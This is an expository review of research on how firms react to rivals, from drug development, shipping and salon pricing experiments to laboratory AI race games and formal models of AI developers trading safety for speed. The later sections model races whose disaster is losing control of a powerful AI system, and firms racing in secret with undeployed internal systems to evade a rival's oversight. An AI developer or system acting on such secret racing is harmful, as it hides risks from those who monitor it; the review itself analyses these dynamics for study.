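Krieger's results concern rivals' failures, and a company might not react to a rival's success in the opposite way. Success would show that the technology works, which should encourage a follower, but it would also bring the rival closer to taking the market. Krieger notes that successes are harder to study because companies may reveal them over several announcements. His data also show only whether a company continued a project, so a company that responded to a rival by running its trials faster would look the same as one that did nothing.

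How much a firm can learn from a rival may depend on how original the rival's work is. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drugs to chemically similar ones that companies developed later. Novel drugs were more likely than minor variations on existing ones to inspire successful drugs. A rival that tries something new may therefore be both a more serious threat and a more useful source of ideas, which makes it hard to tell why a firm begins similar research.

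### When every firm builds at once

Firms can also invest too much because they pay too little attention to their rivals. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk shipping, which carries cargo such as grain, coal and iron ore. When ships' earnings were high, used ship prices rose and owners ordered more new ships. Owners who bought ships at those times later earned low returns.

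Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes. Shipowners expect changes in demand to last longer than they do, and they partly overlook how many ships their competitors will order in response to the same high earnings. The second mistake is easier to make because a new ship usually arrives two to four years after it is ordered, so prices can stay high while the ships that will lower them are still being built.

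Suppose each ship in a fleet of 100 earns $30,000 a day, every additional ship reduces each ship's earnings by $1,000 a day, and an owner needs $20,000 a day to justify buying one. The market has room for 10 more ships. But if owners anticipate only half of the orders their competitors will place, they will keep ordering until they have ordered 20. They will expect each ship to earn $20,000 a day, but it will earn $10,000.

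The evidence for these mistakes is indirect. Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model that can account for the pattern of prices, orders and returns, but those data do not record what owners expected their competitors to do. Overestimating how long demand will last could cause some overbuilding even if an owner predicted every competitor's order correctly. Returns after a boom could also be low because investors were willing to accept less, for example if they considered ships less risky when business was good.

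Firms neglect their rivals in the shipping results and learn from them in Bustamante and Frésard's, but the same firm could do both. A shipowner could take a competitor's order as a sign of strong demand and still forget that the new ship will compete for the same cargo. Both the learning and the neglect would then increase investment. Bustamante and Frésard leave open whether following rivals improves firms' decisions. If small firms learn about demand from larger ones but underestimate how many others are doing the same, they could all build too much.

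## Experiments with firms and in the laboratory

Investment records show what firms did after a rival expanded or failed, but rarely what managers knew about it at the time. An experimenter can choose what information to give managers and randomly select which of them receive it.

### Telling firms what their rivals charge

Kim's field experiment covered 3,218 businesses that offered nail services in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and the San Francisco area. Between June and November 2018, representatives of Yelp, a website for reviews of local businesses, made marketing visits to all of them. About half of the salons, chosen at random, also received a postcard comparing their price for a regular manicure with the prices of their nine nearest competitors, each listed by name. Callers then phoned all the salons every month to ask for their prices, without knowing which had received the postcard.

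Before handing it over, the representatives asked managers who their main competitors were and what those competitors charged. In the 2020 draft of the paper, 46% of firms could not name their main competitors and 58% could not give those competitors' prices, although they could have learned each price in a phone call of less than a minute. Salons with nearby competitors were only slightly better informed. Some managers may have withheld what they knew, so these figures could overstate their ignorance.

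Among salons that did not get the postcard, 17.3% changed their prices in the months after the visit. The postcard raised that share by about 3 percentage points. Salons that had been cheaper than their nearest competitor tended to raise their prices, and more expensive ones tended to cut them. Kim had considered the opposite possibility, that firms would use the information to differentiate themselves. The salons whose prices matched their quality least responded most.

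Price increases outnumbered cuts, and the average price rose by 2.3%, or about 30 cents. If a price cut counts as aggressive, learning about rivals made these firms slightly less aggressive, apparently because some had been undercutting their neighbours without knowing it. Correcting a different belief could have had the opposite effect. *Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996) describes an earlier study of food stores in four US cities, where publishing average prices led prices to fall by about 2%. Shoppers hardly changed their behaviour, so the stores seem to have been responding to each other.

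The salons that received the postcard also got about 15% more calls, page views and requests for directions on Yelp. These show customer interest but do not measure profit, and some of the customers probably came from other salons. The postcard may also have prompted managers to think about their prices in general, but that would not explain why cheap salons tended to raise their prices and expensive ones tended to lower them.

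Kim ran a follow-up experiment to examine why managers hadn't looked for this information, even though it was useful and easy to get. Kim offered free information on competitors to salons that had not received the postcard. Managers were more likely to accept if they first had to reassess how much they knew about their competitors. Kim argues that managers had out-of-date information and so believed they already knew about their competitors. A wrong belief about a rival can last for the same reason, since a manager who feels well informed sees no reason to check.

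The experiment changed what managers knew about rivals' prices but largely not what they knew about rivals' capabilities. A manager who learns that a nearby salon charges $45 still doesn't know whether it could open a second branch or survive a price war. A salon can match a price overnight and change it back the next day, whereas matching a capability takes time and money. Kim's results therefore do not show that a firm would copy a rival's investment, or that it would respond to a stronger rival at all. *The Value of Competitor Demand Information* (2025), a registered field experiment with hotels, concerns how much business competitors are getting rather than their capabilities.

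### Telling firms that a rival has improved

Experiments in Ethiopia came closer to changing beliefs about capability. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and Management Upgrading*, worked with about 1,000 firms in and around Addis Ababa. They grouped the firms by size, age, industry and area of the city, and gave three randomly chosen firms in each group free access to 5.5 hours of video lectures on marketing. They then measured how much the remaining firms would pay for the same course.

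They ran this experiment three times, with a different message to a random selection of the remaining firms each time:

- In 2022, they told firms that three close competitors had received the course free.
- In 2023, they told firms that they had already offered the course to several likely competitors. The other firms heard that very few firms in Ethiopia had received the offer.
- In 2024, they told firms about a newspaper article on a government proposal to make it easier for foreign companies to enter the market.

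Firms in the comparison group were initially willing to pay only about $5 on average, and none of the messages raised average willingness to pay. The 2023 and 2024 messages did make managers perceive more competition, so disbelief alone does not explain the lack of response.

An earlier experiment, in 2019, concerned the risk that a competitor would hire away a manager whom the firm had paid to train. Abebe and colleagues offered firms subsidised training for their middle managers and a generous bonus for the manager, paid one and two years later. Some firms were offered a bonus that depended on the manager's staying. These firms expected a lower risk of losing the manager but were no more likely to apply. Among firms offered an unconditional bonus, 21% applied when the subsidy was 50% of the fee, and raising it to 80% made no difference. Firms may therefore have seen little value in the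 training, whether or not the manager stayed.

The researchers explain this result by saying that many managers did not see a better rival as a threat. In a survey after the experiments, 45% expected their own profits to rise if a competitor received training, and 55% were not worried about competition. A better rival might bring new customers into the market, or move to a different kind of product and leave more room for others. Managers who believed in the second effect were the most likely to expect a benefit. A firm may therefore neither compete harder nor give up when a rival improves, because its managers think the improvement will help the firm or do it no harm. The survey came after the experiments, so its answers suggest a reason for the result but do not test it.

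The true effect may also have been small. In the simple contest between two equal firms for a prize worth V, a course that made a firm 10% more capable would add 0.0244V to its expected profit if the rival had not taken the course, and 0.0232V if the rival had. News of the rival's training should therefore reduce what the firm would pay for the course by about 5%, or 25 cents on a price of $5. The results count against the idea that firms react strongly to a slightly better rival, but they are weak evidence about how firms react to one that is far more capable.

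### Giving up profit to beat a rival

Between 1986 and early 1995, Armstrong and Collopy asked 1,016 people to make pricing decisions for imaginary companies. Most were MBA students in the United States, and almost all had worked full time. In the main version, each participant acted as the marketing manager of "Big Guys", saw what a low and a high price for a new product would earn over five years, and chose one. Some participants saw only their own company's profits. Others also saw a competitor's profits, in one of two conditions that the researchers called "harm" and "beat".

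| Version | Low price: own profit, rival's profit | High price: own profit, rival's profit | Share choosing the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | $40m, not shown | $80m, not shown | 14% |
| Harm | $40m, −$100m | $80m, $40m | 34% |
| Beat | $40m, $20m | $80m, $160m | 60% |

The low price cost the participant's company $40 million in every version. Across Armstrong and Collopy's many variations, more than 40% of the participants who saw a competitor's profits were willing to give up some of their own profits to beat or harm the competitor.

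Some participants may have thought that a price war would pay off after the five years. To test this, the researchers described the pricing decisions as already made and asked which of two managers the company should promote. One had charged a high price and the other a low price, and all their competitors were still in business. With the "harm" profits, 40% of participants promoted the less profitable manager, and with the "beat" profits, 51% did. Some still chose the less profitable manager when the company was about to sell one of the two managers' divisions and both would fetch almost the same price.

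Comparing the two versions also gives a rough test of whether people are more aggressive toward a stronger rival. At the high price, the rival earned twice as much as Big Guys in the "beat" version and half as much in the "harm" version. The original results, 60% for "beat" and 34% for "harm", suggest that people fight harder against a rival that would otherwise come out ahead. But the order reversed when the profits covered 20 years (30% and 45%) and when the divisions had equal value (34% and 52%). Across all five versions of the decision, the combined figures are about 43% for "beat" and 40% for "harm". Seeing a rival's profits made people more competitive, but there is no consistent sign that the rival's strength did.

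Participants with more business training chose the less profitable option more often. Of those starting their course, 38% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had studied strategic planning, though these groups may have differed in other ways. In a randomised comparison, 59% of participants who had read an article urging companies to cut prices and build volume faster than their competitors chose it, compared with 45% of those who had not. A neutral description of the same idea made almost no difference in a similar comparison. Some of this competitiveness may therefore reflect what people think a good manager should do.

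Armstrong and Collopy also cite an experiment by Messick and Thorngate (1967) in which participants played a simple game for real money, which is harder to give up than an imaginary company's $40 million. The game paid most when both players cooperated, but a player could finish ahead only by choosing the competitive option. About a third of participants who saw only their own earnings chose the competitive option. Among those who also saw the other player's earnings, the figure reached almost 90% in the last 20 decisions.

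Armstrong and Collopy studied 20 large US firms whose executives had described their pricing goals to an economist between 1948 and 1951. Over about half a century, the firms that aimed for market share were less profitable and less likely to survive than those that aimed for profit. With only 20 firms in different circumstances, the comparison cannot show that the goals caused the difference. A firm that aims for market share may also cut prices as readily against a weak rival as against a strong one.

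### Failing to notice a rival's reaction

Managers can respond to a rival only if they understand what it is doing. Clark and Montgomery (1996), in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, tested this with Markstrat2, an earlier version of the simulation that Montgomery and colleagues used, in which five teams run competing companies. The 61 Stanford MBA students and 100 executives of a European multinational who took part formed 35 teams. In most rounds, each team recorded whether it was reacting to any of its competitors and whether it thought they had reacted to it. Clark and Montgomery could then compare a team's beliefs about its competitors' reactions with what those competitors had reported.

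Teams reported 123 reactions, and the teams on the receiving end noticed only 26, or 21%. They believed that 75 reactions had occurred, but only those 26, or 35%, were real. Including the cases in which they correctly thought that nothing had happened, teams were right 71% of the time. A team that always assumed nobody was reacting would have been right 76% of the time.

The students and executives gave similar results, and accuracy did not improve as the game went on. Teams answered open questions, so some may have noticed a reaction without mentioning it. Many reactions must also have been hard to recognise, because a team could easily see a competitor's new product but not whether the competitor intended it as a response.

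This weakens one argument for fighting back, that a reputation for retaliation deters attacks. Such a reputation can form only if attackers recognise retaliation. If an attacker had a 21% chance of noticing each reaction, independently of the others, it would have only about an even chance of noticing at least one of three retaliations. Real firms can announce what they are doing and why, but their rivals may not believe them.

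Teams that missed competitors' reactions tended to perform worse. Late in the game, teams that perceived more reactions did better, whether or not their perceptions were correct. Clark and Montgomery take this as possible evidence that paranoia helps performance. A team that thinks it is under attack may work harder and study its competitors more closely. But success could also cause the paranoia, since a successful team might assume that everyone is reacting to it.

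### Entrants who overlook their rivals' skill

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's 1999 experiment on market entry directly examined beliefs about ability. In each round, participants decided independently whether to enter a market with room for a set number of firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If a market had room for four and nine people entered, the five losers would together lose the $50 that the winners gained, and any further entrants would leave the group with an overall loss. The ranking was determined by chance in some rounds and by performance on a test of skill in others.

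More people entered when skill mattered. The difference was larger in sessions where the volunteers had known from the start that their earnings would depend on skill. These volunteers had joined because they thought they were good at the task, and they seem to have made too little allowance for everyone else having joined for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect". Participants also predicted how many people would enter, and many entered even though they expected the entrants as a group to lose money, which means they expected to do better than most of the other entrants.

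The shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's model overlook how many ships their competitors will order. Camerer and Lovallo's participants misjudged how good their competitors were. That mistake could lead firms to overinvest even in an industry that publishes every order.

This can be consistent with the simple contest model, in which a firm that underrates its rival spends too little, because the same mistake can also make the firm more willing to enter. Suppose that two firms are equal, and one wrongly believes that its rival is three times weaker. It expects to make 0.5625V from the contest, whereas with a correct belief it would expect 0.25V. If entry costs 0.4V, only the mistaken firm will enter. Once in, it will put in less effort than a firm with correct beliefs would.

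### An AI race in the laboratory

In 2002, Daniel Zizzo ran a patent-race experiment to test theories like that of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader tries harder than the follower. He found only limited support for them. Tournament experiments have found that people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning, which a model of effort alone does not capture.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added risk to the race. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward 1 step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the short term. It earned a player 2.4 units if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent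 chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players who tied also faced the risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

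Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their choices would depend on their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and each of the others was only just statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

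The rules help to explain why people took risks even when the maximum risk was 90%. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie with 59 units each. If one player chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright with 110.4 units and a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99. But if both always chose Unsafe, they would tie with 68 units each and a 90% risk of losing them, for an average of only 6.8.

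After the main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient was 0.61, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 and would raise a 50% probability to about 65%. The estimate was smaller in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient was 0.28 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

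The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were, and less likely the further ahead, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the player's first-round choice was left out (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses, which assume that position has the same effect whatever the players have just done, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

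Even the significant result applies only when a player and their opponent had both just chosen Safe. Adding the coefficients in the fullest analysis gives the effect in the other situations.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 16% lower |
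| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

Only the first figure has its own published significance test, but the effect of position differed significantly depending on whether the player had just chosen Safe or Unsafe. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the situation that fits the title was probably not the usual one. The data fit the idea that people respond to risk with risk better than the idea that people take risks when they fall behind.

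It is uncertain whether either pattern is causal. Opponents and the level of maximum risk were assigned at random, but who fell behind was not. Players usually get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often, so position partly reflects how willing each player already was to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the link between one round's choice and the next as cause and effect.

The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could take the higher payment from Unsafe at no risk. This choice could be mistaken for fear of falling behind. Many economic models predict that a firm far behind will drop out or spend less, but players could do neither, so the experiment could not have found this response.

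To explain the results, the researchers modeled a population whose members copy successful strategies. The members can use four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice but differ in their first move. The model reproduced the broad pattern across the three levels of risk. But none of the strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model's fit is not evidence that falling behind matters.

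The experiment also bears only indirectly on beliefs about capability. Both players could make the same moves and see each other's progress, so neither had to guess what the other could do. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. Real developers make slower decisions for far higher stakes, and their accidents can harm other people too.

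Role-playing exercises include more of these complications but offer weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of three facilitators who oversaw 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The facilitators recalled that companies generally ended up racing and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. But nobody randomly varied what players believed about their rivals, and the designers built the game partly to teach players about the dangers of advanced AI. Players may have raced because they thought they were expected to in a game about an AI race.

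## Models of AI races in which speed adds risk

In an ordinary patent race, a firm that speeds up can hurt its rival only by winning. Several researchers have modelled races in which going faster also raises the chance of a disaster that harms every competitor, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. A firm in such a race has reason to worry both that a capable rival might win and that the rival might cause the disaster if it hurries.

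A firm that slows down in a dangerous race makes its rival safer as well as itself, whereas a discouraged firm in a patent race saves its own money. A firm that feels threatened can also respond by cutting its safety work, without spending more.

### Why knowing more can add to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each team minds a rival's victory. It also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, a result the paper calls surprising.

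*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model that includes this one as a special case. Two competitors, described as states, each have a capability x and choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s, using the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A competitor's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity.

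In the special case where the better performer always wins, if both sides know that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ smaller than the enmity η, the leader chooses safety of Δ/η and the laggard chooses (1 − η)Δ/η. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. The laggard has given up just enough safety to draw level, so the leader would fall behind if it were any more careful, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If the gap were only 0.09, the chance would be 90%.

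A competitor that knows only its own capability can't react to the gap between itself and its rival. It chooses more safety the stronger it is, because a strong competitor will probably win anyway. The danger then comes from races in which both sides are weak. The table shows the chance of a disaster when enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range.

| What each side knows | Capabilities from 0 to 3 | Capabilities from 0 to 1 |
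|---|---|---|
| Neither side's capability | 0% | 44% |
| Only its own | 13% | 65% |
| Both | 27% | 63% |

In the wider range, each extra piece of knowledge makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues reported. In the narrower range, learning about the rival makes the race very slightly safer. Capability matters less there relative to cutting corners, so the race is dangerous whatever the two sides know.

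### Rivals far apart and rivals close together

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. A competitor whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. Giving up a little safety therefore raises the chance of winning by more in a more decisive race.

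The effect is easiest to see when two equal rivals know they are equal. Each chooses a safety level of 2/(ηm) or 1, whichever is smaller. With enmity (η) of 0.9, they take no risk if m is 2, but the chance of a disaster is 56% if m is 5 and 89% if m is 20. Solving the model for unequal rivals gives the other rows of this table.

| Leader's advantage in capability, known to both | Chance of disaster, m = 5 | Chance of disaster, m = 20 |
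|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 4% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, but they compete harder at the expense of safety when they learn that they are close. Greater decisiveness makes a close race much more dangerous, although it makes a very unequal one slightly safer.

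Which effect dominates depends mainly on decisiveness (m). In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Close rivals who know their positions cut safety because a tiny advantage could decide the race, but this incentive weakens quickly as luck matters more. Competitors who know only their own capability expect a wider gap on average, so a little more luck hardly changes what they do.

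A wrong belief about a rival can be as dangerous as a close race. With m at 5 and enmity at 0.9, a competitor ahead by 1 would choose full safety if it knew its position. If it wrongly thought its rival was its equal, it would choose a safety level of 0.44, which would give it a 56% chance of causing a disaster if it won. Overrating the rival makes the leader more aggressive here, which is the opposite of the discouragement effect.

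Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race for long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its 40. The mistaken belief that the rival was strong had provoked a larger effort. But much of that effort went into making more of an existing weapon, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this from a race to develop a new one.

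They also suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government was about to spend heavily. But the war had also spread by then, so greater enmity could explain the change.

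The danger rises further if the loser's carelessness matters as well as the winner's. If each side's safety contributes half of the total, neither side knows its capability, and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted, unless it would have chosen the maximum in that case. Each side's caution slows only itself, but much of the benefit goes to its rival.

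### Whether the laggard gambles

Competitors in these models choose their level of safety once. If they can instead wait until they understand a technology better, the one that is behind has a harder decision, because its rival may win while it waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this decision, again with states as the competitors. In the model, if enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it gives up some safety for a better chance of winning.

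A numerical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for the laggard, a rival's victory would mean a loss of 60, and the rival will certainly win if the laggard waits. If the laggard gambles by using the risky technology now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing to the rival. Its expected loss is 50 from gambling and 60 from waiting, so it gambles. If a rival's victory meant a loss of only 30, the expected loss from gambling would be 35 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if the loss from a rival's victory were still 60 but it were so far behind that its chance of winning was 5%. With the same chance of disaster, its expected loss from gambling would then be 65.

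When the laggard gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if it catches up, because it can then hope to win without cutting corners. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, whereas in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues a known tie is the most dangerous position. Much of the difference comes from the option to wait. A firm that has caught up in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can keep learning about the technology, but a firm that has drawn level in the other model chooses only once, and a little less safety may win it the race.

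Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can achieve less than expected, or even backfire. The laggard that would lose only 30 from a rival's victory stays out when gambling carries a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research cut that risk to 10% and left its chance of winning at 30%, its expected loss from gambling would be 28, so it would gamble, and its chance of causing a disaster would rise from zero to 10%.

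### How far firms go when they can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep profiting from what they have built.

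If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading technology ends up at least as advanced as a firm would make it if its rival had never started, and no more advanced than a firm would make it if it always believed its rival was about to stop. At that upper limit, a firm left racing alone would choose to stop, so each firm can stop there knowing that the other will follow at once.

In one of their examples, firms share a market according to how advanced their technologies are. The risk of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4. With one set of values for the other quantities, the lower limit is about 1.9 units of development and the upper limit is about 3.5. If the firms split the market equally regardless of their technologies, both limits would be about 1.0. Competition for market share thus takes the technology well beyond the point where firms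 would otherwise stop, even with perfect information.

Fudenberg and Koh partly assume the answer to whether a strong rival makes a firm push harder. In their model, a firm's percentage gain in profit from further progress never shrinks as its rival becomes more advanced. They argue that many profit functions have this property, but assuming it rules out a common form of discouragement, in which a laggard gains less from progress because its rival is too far ahead.

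Cooperation is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and it still faces the risk of disaster. In another example, disaster would strike after one unit of time on average if both firms kept racing. A firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current profits if both firms stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never does. Racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, although stopping can also be an equilibrium.

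With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they may wait for each other and carry the technology past the upper limit. When news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in news, because a firm gains little by holding out when its rival would soon notice it stopping and stop too.

### Trust, and why faster news can make things worse

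A firm may also doubt whether its rival will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that races forever whatever happens. Trust is the odds that the rival is rational, and there are three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop immediately, but racing to disaster is also an equilibrium.
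- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival seems likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most the square of the zone's lower boundary divided by the actual odds.

The guarantee in the high-trust zone is weak near the zone's boundary. The limit is 91% when the odds are 5% above the boundary and 11% when they are three times the boundary.

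Faster news moves the boundaries between these zones because it affects two plans differently. Under the first, both firms stop at an agreed moment, but either could cheat by continuing until it had proof that the other had stopped. Faster news reduces the downside of cheating this way. Under the second, one firm stops without waiting for proof and hopes that its rival will follow. Faster news makes this plan more attractive because a rational rival will follow sooner.

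The table uses the same example, with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, or a probability of about 8%. A firm that stops beside a crazy rival loses 0.44 compared with racing. With a 92% chance that the rival is crazy, the expected loss is 0.40, and a firm will stop only if the benefit is larger than this.

| Average delay in news | Expected benefit of stopping as agreed instead of waiting for proof | Expected benefit of stopping first instead of racing | What rational firms can do |
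|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.10 | Stop together |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Only race |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof is exposed to disaster for a long time, so both firms may as well stop as agreed. Once the average delay falls to about 2.3 units, waiting becomes safe enough that the agreement breaks down. Stopping first is not worthwhile until the delay falls to about 0.56, so faster news makes matters worse between these two values. Below 0.56, cooperation returns in a different form, in which one firm has to stop first.

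In this example, firms can stop with such low trust because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Even a small chance that the rival is sensible is therefore valuable. If the risk were lower or the gains from progress larger, firms would need more trust.

### When firms race and when they pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) followed public calls by AI executives to slow down. It models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the leading technology stays within the safety limit, the most that current safety knowledge can handle. Once the technology passes that limit, the danger continues even if the firms pause. Two firms at the safety limit can either race at top speed or pace, advancing only as fast as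 safety knowledge does.

The payoffs are easy to compare when the hazard, h, is the same however far the technology is beyond the limit. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and it discounts future profits at rate r. If both firms do the same thing, each one's future profits, as a multiple of current profits, are worth

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if they pace forever
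- 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) if they race forever.

Suppose r = 0.06, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.06 − 0.02) = 25, whatever the hazard h, and racing is worth 1 / (0.02 + h).

| Hazard while racing (h) | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 25 | 20 |

Both firms would prefer to race if the hazard were 0.01 and to pace if it were 0.03. Faster progress in safety would favour pacing. If g were 0.8, pacing would be worth 35.7, which is more than racing would be worth even at a hazard of 0.01.

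This compares the payoffs when both firms behave alike and is not the full condition for an equilibrium, which also depends on what one firm could gain by acting differently. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, assuming that firms base their decisions only on their current capabilities and the state of safety:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
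- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

The lower boundary in the example is 0.02, but the upper one depends on α itself. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the upper boundary is 0.05, so at a hazard of 0.03 the firms could end up racing or pacing. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the upper boundary is 0.025, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard. The payoffs in the table are identical in both cases, but in the first case each firm loses more from its rival's progress, so it has more to fear from slowing down alone.

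In the middle region, what a firm does depends on how it expects its rival to respond. One of the paper's simulations starts with a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, its payoff is 0.3396, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the same leader would do better to wait for it. A firm in this region therefore needs to predict whether its rival will race, even if it knows exactly how capable the rival is.

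The firm that is behind never gives up in this model. Under the pacing strategy, it goes at top speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Dropping out would save the laggard no money because development has no direct cost, whereas such savings are the usual source of the discouragement effect in patent races.

### Hidden internal capability

AI developers may have systems more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their second model by supposing that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that has promised to pace could race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival noticed and began to race as well, the firm would have a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. With g at 0.5, a two-year lag would give it a lead of one year's progress at top speed.

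The fear of starting a race can still deter cheating if the lag is short enough. With all rates annual, α at 0.10, β at 0.06 and the other values as before, firms can keep pacing at lags of up to about 0.8 years when the hazard is 0.021, 4.3 years when it is 0.025 and 9.1 years when it is 0.03. A higher hazard makes a race worse for a firm that cheats, so pacing can survive more secrecy. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is below 0.02, and they can sustain it at every lag when the hazard is 0.05 or more.

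These durations depend heavily on invented numbers and are not estimates for real companies. The direction of the effect is more informative, because it gives firms a reason to disclose internal progress that would help them compete if kept private. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. Disclosure would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the lag is.

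The model also assumes that an internal system earns nothing and poses no danger until the firm deploys it. It therefore leaves out accidents during development and any use of the system to speed up further research. If internal systems were dangerous before deployment, a firm that raced in secret would expose itself to the risk sooner, and would also expose its rival without the rival knowing.

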